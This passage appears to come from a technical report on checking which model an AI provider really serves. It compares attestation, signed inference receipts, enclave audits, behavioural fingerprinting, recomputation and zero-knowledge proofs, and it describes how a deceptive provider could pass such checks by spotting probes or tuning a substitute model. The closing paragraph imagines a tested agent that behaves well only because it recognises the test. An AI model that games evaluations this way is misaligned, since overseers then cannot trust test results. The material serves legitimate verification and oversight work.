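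*Ventor-QTest* (2026), a proposal for checking hosted models, distinguishes five kinds of provider behaviour. An honest host may run the right weights on different software. Another may quantise the model without clearly disclosing it. A third may use a mixed pool of servers, some of which occasionally answer with a substantially altered version. A dishonest host may serve a different model and return the requested name. The most deceptive host tries to recognise tests and sends only those requests to the right model. The paper therefore treats the name in a response as evidence to keep, but not as proof of which model ran.

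Methods for checking which system ran differ in whom the checker has to trust. Attestation mainly requires trust in the hardware maker. Behavioural fingerprinting identifies a model from its answers, so the checker has to assume that the provider hasn't tailored them to the test. Recomputation relies on someone who has the weights and can run the model again. A zero-knowledge proof lets the checker verify the result mathematically without relying on that person, but it takes much more computation.

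### Attestation

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware also encrypts the enclave's memory, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what happens inside. A provider that runs a model in an enclave can prove which software is running there:

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes digests of the firmware and software it loads. These digests are called *measurements*.
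2. A secure chip signs the measurements with a key that nobody can extract from it. The signed report is the attestation.
3. The customer checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key, then compares the measurements with those of software that the customer, or somebody the customer trusts, has inspected.

Model weights are usually too large to include in the software image that the hardware measures at startup. The software loads the weights afterwards, computes their digest and includes it in a report. The hardware therefore identifies the weights only indirectly, through the software it measured.

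Ristea and Mavroudis argue that attestation gives a stable reference because any change to the attested configuration produces a different report. But as with OpenAI's backend identifier, a different report doesn't show whether the change matters, so customers would still need the provider's explanation or a new test.

### A receipt for each answer

An attestation usually describes a machine when it started, but a test result depends on individual answers. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes that the software in the enclave sign a receipt for every answer. The proposal is an unfinished draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

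Each receipt has 16 required fields, including digests of the model files, request, response and attestation report, a copy of the measurements, the time, and a unique receipt number. The tester can also send a random number, called a *nonce*, with the request. If the receipt contains the nonce, the provider can't have prepared the receipt before the tester sent the request.

The verifier checks a receipt in four layers: its format, its signature, its fields, and the tester's own rules, such as which model digest to expect. Passing all four doesn't show that an enclave was involved, because anyone can create a signing key and fill in the fields. To establish that, the verifier also has to:

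- obtain the attestation report and check it against the hardware maker's keys
- confirm that the report contains the key that signed the receipt
- confirm that the measurements in the receipt and the report match
- decide whether those measurements belong to acceptable software, and reject an enclave running in debug mode
- check the nonce, or reject any receipt number it has seen before.

In the monitor test, 393 receipts with the expected model digest would be much better evidence of which model ran than 393 replies with the expected name. The testers have the requests and replies, so they could recompute the digests of both and confirm that each receipt belongs to the right exchange.

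Even a receipt that passes every check leaves several things unproved. The digests identify a request and a response, but don't show that the model produced the response from the request. Faulty or malicious software in the enclave could get an answer elsewhere and sign a receipt for it. The model digest identifies the stored files, so the software could still quantise the weights after loading them. The time comes from the enclave software, which may rely on the host's clock. Ristea and Mavroudis's "by construction" claim therefore holds only if the measured software loads, runs and reports the model correctly, and someone has to read the code to establish that it does.

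A set of receipts can also be incomplete, so the testers still need a timestamped plan. The draft has no separate fields for the temperature or the system prompt, and it covers single answers, not the sequence of steps an agent takes.

Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, built a demonstration version and tried it on three platforms in February 2026. It carries out the full check described above only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. One of the other platforms had an NVIDIA H100 GPU with its own protected mode, but the receipt covers only the CPU, so the verifier has to check the GPU separately.

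### Running a whole audit in an enclave

Enclaves can also help when the developer wants to keep the weights secret and the auditor wants to keep the questions secret, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with Fable 5. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run a test that keeps both secret.

The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted weights and the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with a signed statement containing the digests of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, a second enclave serves the model to users. It compares the digest of the loaded weights with the published one and stops if they differ. Each response comes with a statement that links it to the model, the model's audit score and the prompt. This would let an auditor who tested a model in March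 confirm that the April service uses the same weights.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Nitro Enclaves, which don't support GPUs. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
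| No enclave, GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. It was about 10% slower, so isolation itself added little time. Most of the cost came from working without a GPU. The paper's conclusion gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in the paper's table that is the ratio for ordinary cores, and the enclave's ratio is about 48. At 1.84 tokens per second, one answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take an hour and a half.

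Schnabl and colleagues estimate that an enclave with a suitable GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't build one. They also note that the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 did not support several GPUs working together, which the largest models need.

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because the GPU ran the model at 16-bit precision and the processors ran a 4-bit version. The design allows for different precisions by letting an enclave quantise a model and sign a statement that one version came from the other. The developer can then have the small version audited and deploy the full one. The signed statement doesn't show that the two versions behave alike, and Kadadekar found 4-bit versions that refused far fewer harmful requests than their originals. In the prototype, the rates of toxic output were close (2.4% and 2.6%), but that is a difference of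 one answer in 500.

Security researchers have also found ways to attack the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite work from 2021, 2024 and 2025 on information leaks, malicious interrupts and manipulated memory addresses in enclaves. Because the signed report also covers the firmware, a verifier can reject machines with a known flaw, but not those with a flaw only the attacker knows. Attacks that need physical access are a particular problem when the provider is the suspect, because the machines may be in its building.

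Renting machines from a separate cloud company reduces that risk, but the customer then has to trust the cloud company. In the prototype, Amazon both made the secure hardware and operated the machines. Running the same audit on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also make a leak more likely, because breaking into any one enclave could expose the weights or the questions.

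Commercial use of attestation is still limited. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in 2026 that the key-management infrastructure for attested AI services at commercial scale did not yet exist. The closest precedent that Schnabl and colleagues mention is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, whose software outsiders can inspect.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Fingerprinting needs no help from the provider. A tester sends chosen prompts, called probes, to a known copy of the model and stores the answers as a reference. The tester then sends the same probes to the service and measures how much its answers differ from the reference.

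*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) showed that eight probes can be enough to tell many models apart. A good probe gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and settings. Questions about a model's training work well, even when the answers are invented, because the invented answers tend to differ between models. Asking for the model's name is less reliable. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4.

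A small neural network was trained on answers from 42 model versions, each run under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and application design. On combinations it had not seen, it identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight probes and about 90% of the time with three.

That accuracy applies to choosing from a list that always contains the right model. A second version of LLMmap compares answers with a library of stored references, which lets testers add new models without retraining the network. When the network had not been trained on the model it had to identify, accuracy fell from 91% to 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 74% for Llama 3 70B.

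Closely related models are harder to tell apart. The first version of LLMmap often confused Llama 3 70B with other developers' fine-tuned versions of it. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran LLMmap on a different task, tracing modified models back to their originals, and LLMmap ranked the right original first in only 5 of 22 cases. For a safety test, the differences between a model and its modified copies matter most, because a copy may no longer refuse some requests that the original refuses.

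Quantisation can be even harder to detect from the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, with 10,000 training examples per version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as chance. The same kind of classifier had earlier reached about 98% when distinguishing unrelated models and about 80% when distinguishing larger and smaller models from one series.

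The experiment used ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show that the two versions would refuse the same harmful requests.

A provider can also hide a substitution by making it only some of the time. Suppose the distance between a model and its substitute is 6 on the statistic used in Model Equality Testing. If the provider sends a fraction f of requests to the substitute, the expected distance between the model and the mixture is

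6 × f²

If one request in five goes to the substitute, the distance falls to 6 × 0.04 = 0.24. The tester would need far more samples to distinguish that from zero.

### False alarms from honest servers

The tester also has to decide how large a distance counts as a different model. Batching, hardware and number formats can all change a model's answers slightly, so an honest service won't match the reference exactly. The tester can sensibly set the threshold by measuring how much several services known to be honest differ from the reference. But if those services differ by up to 2 and an 8-bit copy differs by 1.5, any threshold low enough to catch the copy will also flag some honest services.

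Ristea and Mavroudis say that OpenAI's backend identifier varies enough to defeat methods that identify a model directly from its outputs. Their survey can't show this because it recorded identifiers, not outputs, but they are right that a fingerprint has to tolerate ordinary changes in serving.

Published false-alarm rates may not cover honest hosts that run the claimed model on different software. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which tests a fingerprinting method on 16 models, counts a false alarm when the method rejects a service running the claimed model in the reference configuration. A low rate on that measure wouldn't show how often the method would reject hosts with other configurations.

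Even a test with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if substitution is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 services use a substitute, and a test catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 59 services will be flagged, but only 9 or 10 of them will be using a substitute. Repeating the test on the flagged services would remove false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a lasting difference in hardware or software.

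Token probabilities give a more sensitive comparison than text, when the provider returns them. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, OpenAI returned up to 20 per token in March 2025 and Anthropic returned none. Another approach is to ask very short questions many times. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds on the observation that models asked for a "random" number favour particular numbers, which differ from model to model.

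None of this is reliable against a provider that prepares for the test. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that a provider can fine-tune a weaker model to pass fingerprint checks, including Model Equality Testing. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest combining public probes, which anyone can repeat, with secret ones that change over time. If the public probes show no change but the secret ones do, the provider may have tuned its model to the public set. The secret probes work only if they look like ordinary traffic and come from accounts the provider doesn't associate with testing.

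### Running the answers again

A verifier who has the model's weights can check the provider's answers directly. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and verifier agree on a full specification, including the weights, number format, temperature and random seed. The verifier then tests whether ordinary numerical noise could explain any differences between the provider's answers and those expected under the specification.

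The verifier gives its own copy of the model the prompt and the provider's answer. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token from the text the provider produced, so one different token doesn't affect the comparison at later positions. If the verifier generated a new answer and compared the two texts, a single choice between two almost equally likely tokens could make everything after it differ. Checking the provider's answer is also faster than generating a new one, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

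In a simple version of the test, the verifier counts the tokens that differ from its predictions. Suppose 1% differ when the provider is honest and 3% when it uses a quantised copy. In 1,000 tokens, the verifier would expect 10 mismatches from an honest provider and 30 from one using the quantised copy. If it raises an alarm at 20 or more, and the mismatches are independent, it will wrongly flag about 0.3% of honest samples and miss about 2% of quantised ones. With 5,000 tokens and a threshold of 100, both error rates fall below 1 in 10,000.

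These figures are invented, and the real rates depend on how much the hardware differs and how much the substitution changes the token probabilities. But they show why the method can detect changes that a text classifier misses. The method compares each token with a specific prediction, so small differences add up over a long answer.

The verifier can rerun a random sample of the answers instead of all of them. If a provider substitutes another model for 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one substituted answer. For a service that gives 30,000 answers, that sample is 1% of the total. The verifier needs hardware that can run the model, and it must choose the sample after the provider has returned the answers.

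For an open model, anyone with such hardware can do this. For a closed model, the provider has to give the weights to someone both sides trust, such as a government institute, or let the verifier's software run in an enclave. The provider also has to disclose the seed and settings, and the verifier needs the complete input, including any hidden system prompt.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider demonstrate a fact about a computation without revealing private data. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, it computes a proof that those weights, run on that prompt, produce that output. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the provider, a hardware maker or a verifier with a copy of the model. If the test report cites the same commitment, a reader can confirm that the service uses the tested weights.

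The drawback is that making the proofs takes a lot of computation. Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* notes substantial overhead for large language models. The approach may become practical for a small model, such as a classifier that blocks harmful requests, before it does for a frontier model.

### Choosing a method

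| Method | Whom the checker must trust | What the provider must do | Cost | How a deceptive provider could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The hardware maker and whoever inspected the software | Run the model in enclaves | 2.2 times ordinary processors in one prototype, perhaps 5 times with GPUs | Break the hardware, or hide a flaw in the inspected software |
| Fingerprinting | Whoever supplied the reference answers | Nothing | From a few requests to many thousands | Recognise the probes, or train a cheaper model to pass |
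| Recomputation | Whoever reruns the model | Share the weights, seed and settings | The share of answers rerun, plus suitable hardware | Keep its changes within the allowed noise |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody who handles the model, only the mathematics and its implementation | Compute a proof for each answer | Orders of magnitude slower | Break the cryptography |

Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulatory decisions and fingerprinting for continuous monitoring. This makes sense because a regulator may be able to require a provider's cooperation, while a researcher or a small customer usually can't. The company in the opening example could start by probing the monitor every day and repeat its control test if the answers changed. Daily probes would detect a replaced model more reliably than they would detect a small change in numerical precision.

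Even if cost is no concern, attestation is sometimes worse than the alternatives. In Anthropic's third serving fault, a software bug sometimes made the chips drop the most probable token. An enclave running that software would still have produced a valid report, because it was the software Anthropic had deployed. Regenerating a sample of answers on a different system could have exposed the error.

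None of these methods shows that the test resembled real use. Suppose a developer tests an agent in a fake company and proves that the deployed weights and software are identical to the tested ones. The agent may still have behaved well only because every employee was called John Doe, which let it recognize that it was being tested.
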